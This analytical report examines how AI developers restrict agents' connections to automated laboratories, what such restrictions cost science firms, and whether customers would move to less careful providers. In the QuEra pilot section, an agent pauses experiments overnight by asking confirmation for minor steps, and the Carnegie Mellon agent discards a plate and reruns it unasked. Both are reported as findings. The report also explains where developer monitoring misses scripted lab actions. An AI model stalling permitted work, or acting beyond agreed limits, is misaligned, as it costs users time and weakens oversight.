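# Restricting AI Agents' Access to Laboratories: Costs to Science Firms and the Risk of Moving Customers to Less Careful Developers

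## What is a laboratory connection, and which firms depend on one?

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that can plan a task, operate other software and act on the results. Some agents now run laboratory experiments. The model picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the model uses the measurements to pick the next one. A laboratory connection is any software link through which an agent can operate an instrument, submit an experiment to a laboratory or order biological material. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that develop the most capable models can limit these links, because an agent that can run a drug experiment might also help someone make a weapon. Such a limit, called a connection restriction, may be a ban, an approval step or a check on the customer. It also affects the start-ups, automated laboratories and drug companies that have built their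 work on the models.

### From a scientist's goal to a liquid handler and back

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues gave GPT-5 a harmless task, which was to make a common test protein more cheaply. They connected the model, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to a cloud lab in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. A cloud lab is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers, who submit instructions by software. The lab made the protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of living cells. Because the ingredients interact, the cheapest recipe is hard to work out on paper, and the practical approach is to test a large number of recipes.

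The team gave GPT-5 the goal and a list of reagents. An ordinary customer would send the same things through a frontier API, which is paid programmatic access to one of the most capable models, hosted by its developer. OpenAI was a partner in this research, so it saw more of the work than it would of a customer's. GPT-5 returned a structured data file describing one plastic plate with 384 small wells, which held 78 recipes in four copies each, plus controls. In a typical agent, this kind of output is a tool call, a message in a fixed format that instructs other software to do something. Coded rules then checked the file for stock, volumes and plate layout. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed.

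Designs that passed went to Catalyst, Ginkgo's software for scheduling work on its robots. Robotic arms and a track carried each plate between instruments. Liquid handlers, machines that dispense very small measured volumes, added the chemicals, DNA and cell extract. The plate then sat at 30°C, usually for 20 hours, before a plate reader measured how brightly each well glowed. Software turned the readings into protein yields and sent them back as another data file to GPT-5, which then designed the next batch.

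Six rounds took six months and covered 480 plates and 29,527 recipes. The cost per gram of protein fell to $422, from $698 in the best earlier work. Ginkgo staff still wrote all the Catalyst protocols and loaded the reagents, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the need for human oversight among the project's limitations. The coded rules tested whether a robot could carry out a design, not whether the design was safe. Only the fixed list of reagents limited what the model could make.

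How much of this an AI developer can see depends on who runs which computers. The developer owns or controls the servers that run the model, but not the computers that run the scheduler and the robots.

| Stage | What the AI developer can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| A customer opens an account | Payment details and any proof of identity it asks for | Access to the model |
| The goal reaches the model | The full request | The request, by refusing it or rerouting it to a weaker model |
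| The model issues a tool call or a design | The full output, though perhaps not its destination | The output, before it leaves the servers |
| Laboratory software checks and schedules the run | Nothing, unless the laboratory reports it | Nothing directly |
| Robots carry out the run | Nothing, unless the laboratory reports it | Nothing directly |
| Results return to the model | Whatever the customer sends back | The next round |

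Even in the stages a developer can see, it can miss some activity. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes a common software driver for laboratory and factory equipment, with simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". An agent can issue these commands one at a time or write them into a script, which the devices then follow without the model reasoning at each step. The quantum-computing company QuEra used the standard to have scripts written. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, Anthropic's model Claude produced conventional control software for QuEra's lasers, which recovered from 695 of 700 test disturbances. A developer in Anthropic's position sees such a script when the model writes it but may not see any later run. A restriction that relies on watching each action would therefore have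 to deal with scripts separately.

### Who buys what

Autonomous-science firms, whose products or research depend on AI agents choosing and running experiments, are in principle the most exposed. For example, researchers at Tetsuwan Scientific connected the Model Hardware Standard to the company's automated biology platform and ran DNA tests to profile pollution in a Californian creek. Such a firm buys both reasoning and tool calls from an AI developer, so that the model can choose an experiment, issue the commands that run it and interpret the result. Without the tool calls, the firm could still get good advice from the model, but its laboratory would no longer be autonomous.

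Cloud labs sell the physical work of running experiments, and they need less from an AI developer directly. Some build a language model into their own ordering software, where it can adjust an experiment between cycles (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025, *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*). Their larger risk is probably indirect, because if agents cannot submit experiments, cloud labs lose the orders those agents would have placed.

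The number of such orders is uncertain because the business is small. RAND, a US research organisation, identified 15 cloud lab organisations worldwide in its April 2025 overview, *Documenting Cloud Labs and Examining How Remotely Operated Automated Laboratories Could Enable Bad Actors*. That figure may overstate the market. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the 15 appear to be private companies' internal platforms, closed to outside scientists and start-ups. The essay names Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo as the three main commercial services. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and new customers must work with its staff to adapt their protocols to its machines and software.

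Brockmann and colleagues report that the first cloud labs were in the United States and the United Kingdom, followed by labs in China, Canada and Singapore. A US rule alone would therefore not cover all of them. The number of US cloud labs may also grow, because a bill before Congress would have the National Science Foundation create at least five new ones within four years, according to a summary by the congressional commission on biotechnology (NSCEB, *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act (Cloud LAB Act)*, 2026).

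Pharmaceutical companies buy AI for the widest range of work, much of which doesn't involve laboratory instruments. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* offers help from early discovery through to commercialisation, and its intended users include clinical coordinators and regulatory managers as well as researchers. Some companies do connect equipment. Researchers at the drug company Genentech, for example, tested the Model Hardware Standard on a routine protein measurement that needs a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader to work together. But a drug company could lose its laboratory connections and still keep most of what it pays for.

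The categories overlap. Ginkgo is a cloud lab that also develops laboratory automation, and Strateos has worked with the drug company Eli Lilly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a review from August 2026, describes "virtual" drug companies that have scientific and computing expertise but no complete laboratory of their own. According to the review, cloud labs make these companies possible. A virtual company that hands its experiments to agents needs both a model and a cloud lab, so a restriction on the link between them would harm it more than it would harm Genentech.

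### Four ways to restrict a connection

The broadest restriction is a ban on any customer linking the model to a laboratory. Under such a ban, the Ginkgo team could still have asked GPT-5 for recipes, but a person would have had to take them to the laboratory. The ban would be hard to enforce because the link is often the customer's own code, as it was in Boston, and the developer may not be able to tell from a file of recipes that a robot will read it.

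Human approval leaves the connection in place but requires a person to sign off each action or order before it takes effect. How much work this adds depends largely on what each approval covers. The Boston project would have needed six approvals if each covered a round, 480 if each covered a plate, and far more if each covered a single dispensing step. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) offers a middle course, listing human authorisation at "safety-critical stages" among the safeguards for laboratories.

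A developer can instead open laboratory connections only to verified customers. It checks the customer's identity and the institution behind the account, but doesn't screen individual experiments. This is a form of trusted access, which gives vetted customers capabilities withheld from the public. Cloud labs could run similar checks, and *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) relays proposals that they do so through a security consortium.

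The narrowest form of restriction blocks only risky protocols, such as work with dangerous pathogens. The protein experiment would pass if the safeguard correctly classified it as harmless, and blocking it would be a false positive. A safeguard could also miss dangerous work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that warning signs may be spread across many tool calls, code runs and data requests. A developer that judged each call by itself could approve a dangerous series of steps because each one looked ordinary.

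All four differ from a biology block, which is a developer's refusal or rerouting of biology requests whether or not a laboratory is connected. For example, Anthropic does not offer protein design and some other research biology for general use in its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven models on choosing and running biological software, with no laboratory attached. Closed models often refused, or a content filter stopped them, especially when a task involved viral proteins.

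A ban on all laboratory connections and a block on biology affect different users. The ban would stop QuEra from tuning its lasers with an agent, though that work involves no biology. The biology block would stop a computational biologist who has never ordered an experiment, but not QuEra. Evidence on the cost of a biology block is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to the cost of a connection restriction.

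### The case for restricting, and two objections

The security argument concerns people who want to do harm but lack the skill. Specialised biological software is hard to use because somebody has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, fix its errors and interpret its output. The Frontier Model Forum argues that agents may take over much of this work, and that they could be dangerous just by making existing capabilities easier to use, without advancing the science. It expects that agents will soon coordinate several tools across a whole workflow, from planning an experiment to interpreting the data and trying again. Cloud labs would lower the barrier further by letting the same agent move from design to physical work. For higher-risk workflows, the Forum suggests access limits and human review, among other safeguards.

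Some evidence supports the worry. Agents matched or exceeded the expert baseline on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of practical molecular-biology tasks that includes work with a liquid-handling robot. Results with human novices are more mixed. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, compares two studies in Asia Times. In one, by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices with language models were four times more accurate on biosecurity-related tasks, such as troubleshooting virology protocols, than novices without them. In the other, led by the non-profit Active Site, AI help made no significant difference to whether novices could complete the full laboratory workflow for producing a virus, although novices with AI help succeeded more often on most of the separate tasks. Doing the work at the bench seems to be a separate hurdle from knowing what to do, and a laboratory connection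 matters because it might remove that hurdle.

Brockmann and colleagues note that a cloud lab could help someone develop and test a weapon, but that producing it at scale and dispersing it would remain serious obstacles. They also doubt that the limited screening now in place would deter a determined customer who can hide their identity. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* gives two reasons for less concern. Laboratory staff ask about a customer's protocol and purpose before anything runs, and much of the most dangerous work is too bespoke for machines suited to repetitive tasks. This is reassuring about today's cloud labs but less so about the next few years, because the slow, personal process of signing up a customer protects against misuse only by accident, and laboratories have strong commercial reasons to shorten it.

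The first objection to a restriction is that it burdens the customers who obey it. They will mostly be doing work like the protein experiment, and they will have to wait longer, assign staff to approve runs, or accept that their product no longer does what they sold it to do.

The other objection is that restricted activity may move to another provider instead of ending or passing through checks. Switching providers is becoming technically easier. Anthropic designed its hardware standard to work with any developer's model, so a laboratory that adopts it can change models and keep its instruments connected. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) quotes the aim of avoiding "vendor lock-in for scientists". The physical work can move as well. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises the possibility that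 agents will send synthesis requests to unregulated, decentralised hardware if cloud labs become secure, and Turner warns that an overreaction could send talent and investment elsewhere while the technology advances anyway.

There is some conflict between the objection that restrictions impose costs on science firms and the objection that they move customers to less careful developers. A firm that can change models cheaply loses little from a restriction, while one that cannot change bears the full cost but remains subject to the developer's checks. Both objections apply fully only if they concern different customers: a legitimate company that has built its systems around one model stays and bears the cost, while someone with bad intentions, who needs just one permissive provider, leaves.

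## What do AI developers restrict today?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to forbid its customers from connecting a model to a laboratory, and both are helping scientists connect models to more tools. Both forbid weapons work and reserve their strongest biology models for organisations they have vetted. In late 2026, science firms therefore face rules about who they are and what kind of biology they do. An outright ban on laboratory connections is still only a proposal at these two companies, so part of the case against bans concerns costs that firms do not yet face.

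### What the usage policies prohibit

Every customer of an AI developer accepts a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* rule out "weapons development, procurement, or use", including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The ban on procurement matters for laboratories because it covers agents that order material for a weapon, not only those that design one. The clause predates OpenAI's specialised biology models, since it was already in *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its users or anyone else, and customers can appeal.

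Anthropic's clause is more detailed. According to the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a third-party tracker of company terms, the May 2026 version prohibited making biological weapons or their precursors, including modifying them to evade detection or medical treatment. It also prohibited getting around regulatory controls to acquire them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not categorically exclude any industry or line of business that complies with its rules, and that includes laboratory businesses.

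Both clauses depend on the customer's purpose, so a firm could connect a model to every instrument in its building without violating them, but someone who used a chat window to plan an attack would be in violation. People planning attacks are unlikely to say so, so the prohibition's effectiveness depends on how well the developer monitors use.

Anthropic requires human oversight for some high-risk uses, which is similar to requiring approval for laboratory actions. But Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limits this requirement to consumer-facing uses in areas such as law, finance and employment, and excludes business-to-business uses. The requirement would therefore not apply to a drug company that let Claude run a plate reader. Anthropic has separate guidelines for agents, but it is unclear whether they specifically cover laboratory instruments.

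The two companies' conduct also suggests that neither has a general ban on using agents in laboratories. OpenAI was a partner in the Boston protein experiment, and Anthropic has released software for connecting instruments to agents. Individual contracts are private, however, and could contain tighter terms.

It is not established whether Google, xAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot restrict AI agents' access to laboratories. Google DeepMind set out an approach to "bioresilience" in July 2026, but it is unclear whether that approach limits the use of laboratory instruments or biological orders. Written terms might matter less for Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot because all four have released open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models without sending requests to the developer, so the developer has no chance to refuse them.

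### OpenAI's terms for GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is a family of OpenAI models for life-science research, from literature reviews to experiment planning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it launched on 16 April for qualified enterprise customers in the United States, and the drug companies Amgen and Moderna were among the early users. On 11 September, OpenAI ended the research preview and made the models available to eligible organisations worldwide.

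Developers are cautious partly because of what the models can do. OpenAI and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences and compared it with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at generating new sequences. The best of ten overstates the model's typical performance, but a customer with a laboratory could make a similar selection by testing all ten.

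An organisation has to meet three criteria to get access:

- **Beneficial use.** It must do legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit.
- **Governance and safety oversight.** OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the preview, asks for procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety.
- **Controlled access.** It must give the model only to staff with an approved need, remove their access promptly when that need ends, and protect accounts from intruders.

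The person who submits the form also goes through a government identity check and supplies basic business information. OpenAI asks what the organisation plans to do with the model, but its published terms don't require approval for each experiment.

The customer then handles much of the daily control. Staff use the model in a managed workspace, an area of ChatGPT that their organisation's administrators run. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* tells the owner of an enterprise workspace to create a role for approved users and leave the model off for everyone else. The newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, also stays off for its first two weeks unless an administrator turns it on.

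OpenAI has since divided access into two tiers. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work, such as analysing data and interpreting protocols, and uses an older model. Discovery customers need a further review to move up to Research, and until then OpenAI monitors them more strictly than Research customers.

Of OpenAI's terms for GPT-Rosalind, those on API use restrict autonomous-science firms most. An organisation needs separate approval to call the model from its own software, and it can do so only for internal research, not for customer-facing products or external commercial applications. A virtual drug company with this approval could have GPT-Rosalind design experiments for its own programme and, as far as the published terms go, send them to a cloud lab. The cloud lab could not build GPT-Rosalind into the ordering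 software it offers to customers, and a start-up could not sell an agent that runs on GPT-Rosalind. Both would have to use a more general model.

OpenAI's plan for academic labs in the United States doesn't include API access. A lab on that plan could ask GPT-Rosalind for a set of recipes, but it could not run an automated loop like the one in Boston, which would require the lab's scheduling software to call the model.

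None of this amounts to a rule on laboratory instruments. OpenAI chose to restrict GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model, but released a free plug-in alongside it that anyone can use with the company's general models. The plug-in connects OpenAI's models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, though these are data and software, not robots.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

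Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable, the version for general use, has safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted organisations. Life-science researchers can now apply to use its advanced biology capabilities through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

This route opened gradually over the second half of 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offered possible exemptions to projects that might trigger its biology classifiers, the programs that flag risky requests. In August, Anthropic said researchers in biology and chemistry would still have to use its Opus models, because Fable would continue to block professional work in biology and drug development. By then it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was developing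 with the US government. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised to open enrolment to scientists soon.

The programme is harder to assess than OpenAI's because Anthropic did not list the criteria applicants must meet, or the safeguards it relaxes for them, when it announced Mythos 5.2. Its test results suggest indirectly that the safeguards matter little for scientific work in general but much more in areas such as protein design. On a set of scientific tasks for agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. For designing new proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic reports a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and none for Fable 5.2.

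Verified customers must also accept some conditions. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It plans an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that would automatically monitor prompts and responses stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, eligible security customers with existing zero-data-retention agreements can keep those agreements. Anthropic announced no such exception for life scientists. A drug company with unpublished compounds to protect may find data retention harder to accept than the vetting.

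Access also depends on the US government. Anthropic withdrew an earlier model, Mythos 5, and restored it to some American organisations only after the government approved. A firm that builds its laboratory around Mythos therefore takes a political risk that it would avoid with a less restricted model.

Anthropic also has its own laboratory for physical experiments, as Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, confirmed in a Reuters interview carried in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic wants Claude to direct robots there with limited human intervention, while a spokesperson called human oversight essential for safety. The spokesperson's statement is the closest Anthropic comes to a human-approval rule for laboratories, but it expresses the company's view and does not bind customers. Anthropic also intends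 to run drug programmes, so it may come to compete with some of the firms whose access it decides.

### How the Model Hardware Standard works

Anthropic previewed its Model Hardware Standard on 27 August 2026. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the company's first venture into AI for physical equipment. Laboratory devices tend to have their own programming interfaces, so getting several to work together usually takes specialists weeks or months. Anthropic claims that the standard cuts this to hours or minutes.

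The central component is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. It has two kinds of commands, "read" commands that get information from a device and "write" commands that change a setting. The driver also presents every device in the same format, so an agent can find the device on a network without a custom translation program.

An agent still needs some facts about a machine that the machine's code may not contain, such as the weight of a robotic arm. Users supply these in ordinary language, by typing them in or answering an agent's questions. The driver then produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. With that file, an agent can operate equipment it has never encountered before. The agent sends commands through a command line, code files or the Model Context Protocol, a common format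 for connecting models to outside tools.

The safety limits seem better suited to preventing accidents than misuse. A temperature limit could stop an agent from overheating an incubator, but many dangerous bacteria grow at the same temperature as harmless ones. The file also relies on what the user enters about the machine, so it is a weak check on a dishonest user. A restriction that separates reading from writing may be more useful. A laboratory could let an agent read every instrument freely but require a person to approve each write command, although Anthropic has not announced such a rule.

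For now, Anthropic controls who gets the standard. Research laboratories and advanced manufacturers apply for the preview, and the company is working with the first group on safety evaluations. This is a kind of connection restriction, because only selected customers can use the standard to link AI to a laboratory. But it covers only one way of making that link. Anthropic says many developers already use Claude Code, its programming agent, with individual pieces of equipment. The Boston team had also connected GPT-5 to a whole laboratory before the standard existed.

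The standard does not remove the biology safeguards either. A drug laboratory could use it to connect its instruments to Fable and find that the safeguards still block the biology work. The laboratory would then need Opus or verified access to Mythos.

### What control remains after an open release

Anthropic plans to make the standard open source but has not given a date. If it uses the term in the usual sense, anyone will be able to copy the software, change it and use it for any purpose. The application step would then no longer limit who can use the software, and Anthropic could not recall copies already downloaded. Users could also remove safety limits that only the driver enforces.

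Anthropic would still control Claude. It could refuse a dangerous request, suspend an account or require verification for certain kinds of biology, whichever driver the customer used. These controls would not affect a laboratory that ran the driver with another company's model, which the standard allows.

Some control would pass to the companies that make and run the equipment. Tecan is adding support for the standard to its Fluent liquid handlers, and Automata is adding it to its laboratory automation platform. Either company could in principle require a login, record commands or refuse certain operations, and a cloud lab could do the same for remote customers. A shared driver might help, because safety engineers could write a check once and apply it to many machines. The check would work as a restriction only if laboratories could not switch it off. Second-hand instruments and those a laboratory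 controls with its own code would be hard to cover.

However, keeping the standard closed would not prevent much. A capable laboratory can already write its own connections, so secrecy would mostly delay it by the weeks or months that integration takes. That delay is greatest for a laboratory with many incompatible devices, and a small group trying to make a weapon might have only a few instruments or might operate them by hand. But the groups that most need an agent's help are also the least able to write the connections themselves, so an easy, well-documented driver could help them substantially.

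Anthropic says it will publish what it learns from the preview as guidance on using the standard safely. It is also preparing a "physical safety roadmap" to strengthen its policies and enforcement against misuse. The guidance will help careful laboratories avoid accidents, but no one has to follow it, and Anthropic can enforce its policies only against its own customers.

### The rules side by side

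In the table below, "none found" means we found no such rule in the developer's published terms, and "not established" means the question is unresolved.

| Developer | Ban on laboratory connections | Human approval of laboratory actions | Verified customers only | Risky protocols blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None found | None found | No general rule found for laboratory connections; GPT-Rosalind requires approval | Prohibits weapons work; biology safeguards on GPT-Rosalind differ by tier |
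| Anthropic | None found | None found | Model Hardware Standard by application during the preview; advanced biology on Mythos requires verification | Prohibits weapons work; Fable blocks or limits risky biology, with or without a laboratory |
| Google | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
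| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Mistral | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| DeepSeek | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Moonshot | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

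## How much would a restriction slow automated experiments?

How much a connection restriction would slow a laboratory depends on how fast the laboratory works without one. Having a person approve each round of experiments would only slightly delay a project that finishes one round a month, but a project that runs an experiment every few minutes may have to stop altogether. AI developers and their partners have published results from both kinds of project, but none of them measured the effect of a restriction, so any estimate has to combine their figures with assumptions.

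### What connected agents have done so far

The Boston protein project is the largest example. Its best recipe cut the cost per gram by 40% and raised the yield by 27% compared with the best earlier work. The project's size is less certain, because Smith and colleagues report 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in their results but 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates in their discussion. OpenAI uses the larger figures in its announcement, and neither document explains the difference.

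Besides loading the machines, people diluted ingredients that the robots were dispensing unreliably and bought extra ones that GPT-5 had suggested. After the third round they switched to a new DNA design and a better way of preparing the cell extract. They then gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper that described the previous record. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but so much had changed at once that it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the model. The $422 figure also comes from reactions the team ran by hand in small tubes. The team reported no comparison with recipes chosen by people or by a conventional optimisation program.

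The other main results come from pilots of Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard. QuEra used it to recover lasers that had drifted off their set frequency, a job that takes a human expert 5 to 10 minutes. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), the program Claude wrote took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for milder faults and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. QuEra's earlier, hand-written program worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' accounts.

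QuEra also had Claude tune the laser's control settings, which took 363 experiments over 16 unattended hours. Engineers still reviewed the project's steps, and the laser specialist more than once stopped the agent from pursuing something that looked right but was wrong. Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware. It also tended to ask for confirmation before any action it judged slightly risky, so some experiments stayed paused all night. The pilot covered one subsystem and did not show that an agent could maintain a whole quantum computer, according to The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process*.

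At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran dose-response tests, which measure how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. The team used a dye in place of a drug. Anthropic reports that the work went about three times faster than before. Connecting the equipment took about eight hours, whereas a vendor would usually need several weeks. The first curve was poor because the highest concentration was too strong to measure properly. The agent discarded the plate, halved that concentration and ran the test again without asking anyone.

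Genentech's agent needed more help. Claude worked out how fast a robot should draw up two liquids, and the company's experts considered its answers reasonable. But when bubbles caused an error, Claude retried in the same well, which made more bubbles. Researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and tell it to move to a clean well. Buntz (2026) also notes in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

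All of these results come from organisations with an interest in the outcome. Employees of Ginkgo and OpenAI wrote the protein study, and the two companies released the preprint themselves, as R&D World reported. Anthropic published the pilot results with partners it had selected, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them while access to the standard is limited. Some details also conflict. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, published by elmerdata.ai, notes that Anthropic says QuEra's earlier program took a team several months to write, while QuEra says two to three weeks. If the partners overstate how much time automation saves, their results also overstate how much a restriction would slow experiments. They did publish their failures, though, which makes their accounts more credible.

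### The delay from waiting for approval

The calculations below use round numbers to show which features of a restriction matter. They do not predict what any particular laboratory would lose.

If a round of experiments takes T hours and approval delays the next round by r hours, the project takes a fraction r/T longer. With 24-hour rounds, a 4-hour review makes the project 17% longer. If each round ends at 5 p.m. and nobody reviews it until 9 a.m., the 16-hour wait makes the project 67% longer. Over 30 days, the laboratory would complete about 26 rounds with the 4-hour wait and 18 with the 16-hour wait, instead of 30.

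The 17% figure is optimistic because it assumes a reviewer is always available. Suppose reviewers work from nine to five, and a round finishes at one in the afternoon. They approve the next round at five, and it finishes at five the following day. They review it the next morning and approve another round at one, which finishes at one the day after. Those two rounds have taken 72 hours instead of 48, so the 4-hour reviews make the project take 50% longer, even without counting weekends.

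The effect on the Boston project would have been much smaller. Its six rounds took six months, an average of about 30 days each, so even a 16-hour wait before every round would have added only about 2%. Ordinary congestion caused similar delays. When the cloud lab was busy, plates that should have incubated for 20 hours sometimes stayed in for up to 30.

At the other extreme, QuEra's tuning run averaged one experiment every 2.6 minutes. If each experiment had needed a one-minute approval, the run would have taken 38% longer and someone would have had to stay at a screen all night. If nobody had been there, the run would have stopped at the first request.

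Laboratories can reduce these delays by timing rounds to finish in the morning or by running a second project while the first waits. Neither helps much when one experiment takes minutes and the next depends on its result.

Under a ban, copying designs and results by hand in Boston would have taken about 48 hours, assuming five minutes for each of 580 plates. That would have been tedious but possible, whereas QuEra's overnight run would have been impractical. A customer check would delay only a customer's first project. If the check took two weeks, it would add about 8% to a six-month project.

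### How much work approval creates

Approval also takes up staff time. If a person spent one minute approving each of the 36,000 recipes in the Boston project, the work would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks full-time. The lower count of 29,527 recipes would take 492 hours. The table compares approving each recipe with broader approvals. The times are assumptions, and the three protocol approvals would cover the original method, the added ingredients, and the later change of DNA and cell extract.

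| What each approval covers | Number of approvals | Assumed time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recipe | 36,000 | 1 minute | 600 hours |
| One plate | 580 | 10 minutes | 97 hours |
| One round | 6 | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| One protocol | 3 | 2 hours | 6 hours |

Approving every recipe would be the most expensive option and would add very little security. The recipes were different mixtures of ingredients from a fixed list, and the DNA determined which protein they made. A reviewer who had checked the DNA and the ingredients would learn almost nothing about misuse from the next 36,000 lists of volumes. After the first few hundred, the reviewer would probably approve them without reading. elmerdata.ai warns about such reflexive approval and suggests that laboratories authorise a procedure and a budget in advance, then send only significant departures to a person.

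Deciding what counts as significant is difficult. When Carnegie Mellon's agent discarded a plate and halved the top concentration, it used more material and changed the experiment, but most scientists would probably have done the same. A laboratory could allow such changes in advance by setting a range of concentrations and a maximum number of plates.

Approval by protocol also works less well when the agent changes the biological material. If GPT-5 had designed a new protein in every round, one approval at the start would have covered very little of what the laboratory later made. A person or screening software would have had to check each new design. A sensible restriction might therefore require approval for new DNA, organisms or hazardous ingredients, but not for changes in volume or temperature within agreed limits.

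### What false positives do to a long run

A safeguard that blocks only risky protocols doesn't require routine approval, so most of the delay it causes comes from false positives. If it wrongly stops each of the agent's calls independently with probability p, a run of n calls finishes without interruption with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Calls in the run | Chance of finishing untouched if p = 1% | Chance if p = 0.15% |
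|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 86% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 22% |

An error rate that would hardly bother someone asking a chatbot ten questions could make a long automated run unreliable. If a developer reports only the share of requests it blocks, customers may get a poor idea of how often their experiments will fail, because that also depends on how many calls a typical run makes.

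The delay depends on how quickly someone can clear a false positive. If a round involves n calls, each with a probability p of a false positive that stops the run for h hours, the average delay is n × p × h. With 100 calls and a 16-hour wait, the average delay is 16 hours at p = 1% and 2.4 hours at p = 0.15%. The first is as long as a compulsory overnight wait and adds 67% to a 24-hour round, while the second adds 10%. A fast appeals process could therefore save a laboratory as much time as a more accurate safeguard. Cutting the wait from 16 hours to 2.4 would reduce the delay as much as cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.15%.

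Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A safeguard that wrongly flags a harmless viral protein as dangerous will probably repeat the error throughout the project. At the same average error rate, more runs would then finish without interruption than the formula predicts, but a few projects might be unable to proceed at all. An average across all customers would hide those blocked projects.

The timing of a stop also matters. If a safeguard rejects a design before the robots start, the laboratory loses time but no material, whereas a stop halfway through can spoil the samples. Agilent's *Assay development guidelines and protocol notes*, for users of one of its liquid-handling machines, describes a protocol that pauses until an operator clicks "Continue". During the pause, the machine keeps its heating station at 60°C, so a sample that should spend ten minutes there could spend all night.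 Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, says errors in overnight cell-culture runs could ruin an experiment and set a laboratory back by months. The company was announcing a product that recovers from errors, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise this.

Developers could avoid much of this damage by checking the whole plan before a run begins, but an agent may change the plan in response to results. Developers could then let the current step finish and block only the next one, although that would be a poor rule if the current step were the dangerous one.

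These interruptions would slow some laboratories only during development. QuEra's finished controller runs without Claude, so safeguards on the model can't stop it. Across the pilots, noze likewise sees the agent producing something that the laboratory can then use without it. A project like the Boston one is more exposed because it needs the model after every round.

### Costs that the calculations leave out

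A restriction can require a laboratory to rebuild its software. An approval step needs a screen that shows the reviewer what the agent wants to do, a way to pause the instruments safely and a record of who approved the action. If the laboratory changes models instead, it may have to rewrite its instructions for the model and the code that interprets the model's output. Connecting equipment may now be quick, since it took eight hours at Carnegie Mellon, but that was only one demonstration.

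Testing the new arrangement may take longer than building it. QuEra ran 700 timed trials on its laser controller, 100 for each of seven kinds of fault. It could do this quickly because most trials lasted seconds. If every trial needed a 20-hour incubation, a laboratory would have to run many at once or settle for far fewer. A drug company may also have to document the change for regulators. Laboratories may have to repeat this work if a developer later withdraws a model or changes its safeguards.

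Leaving instruments idle for 16 hours may cost less than a few hours of a specialist's time. QuEra's agent controlled about $0.7 million of hardware. If that hardware lasts five years, it costs about $16 an hour, counting every hour of the day, so a 16-hour wait wastes roughly $256. The loss is larger if the laboratory is fully booked, because the wait then takes time from other experiments.

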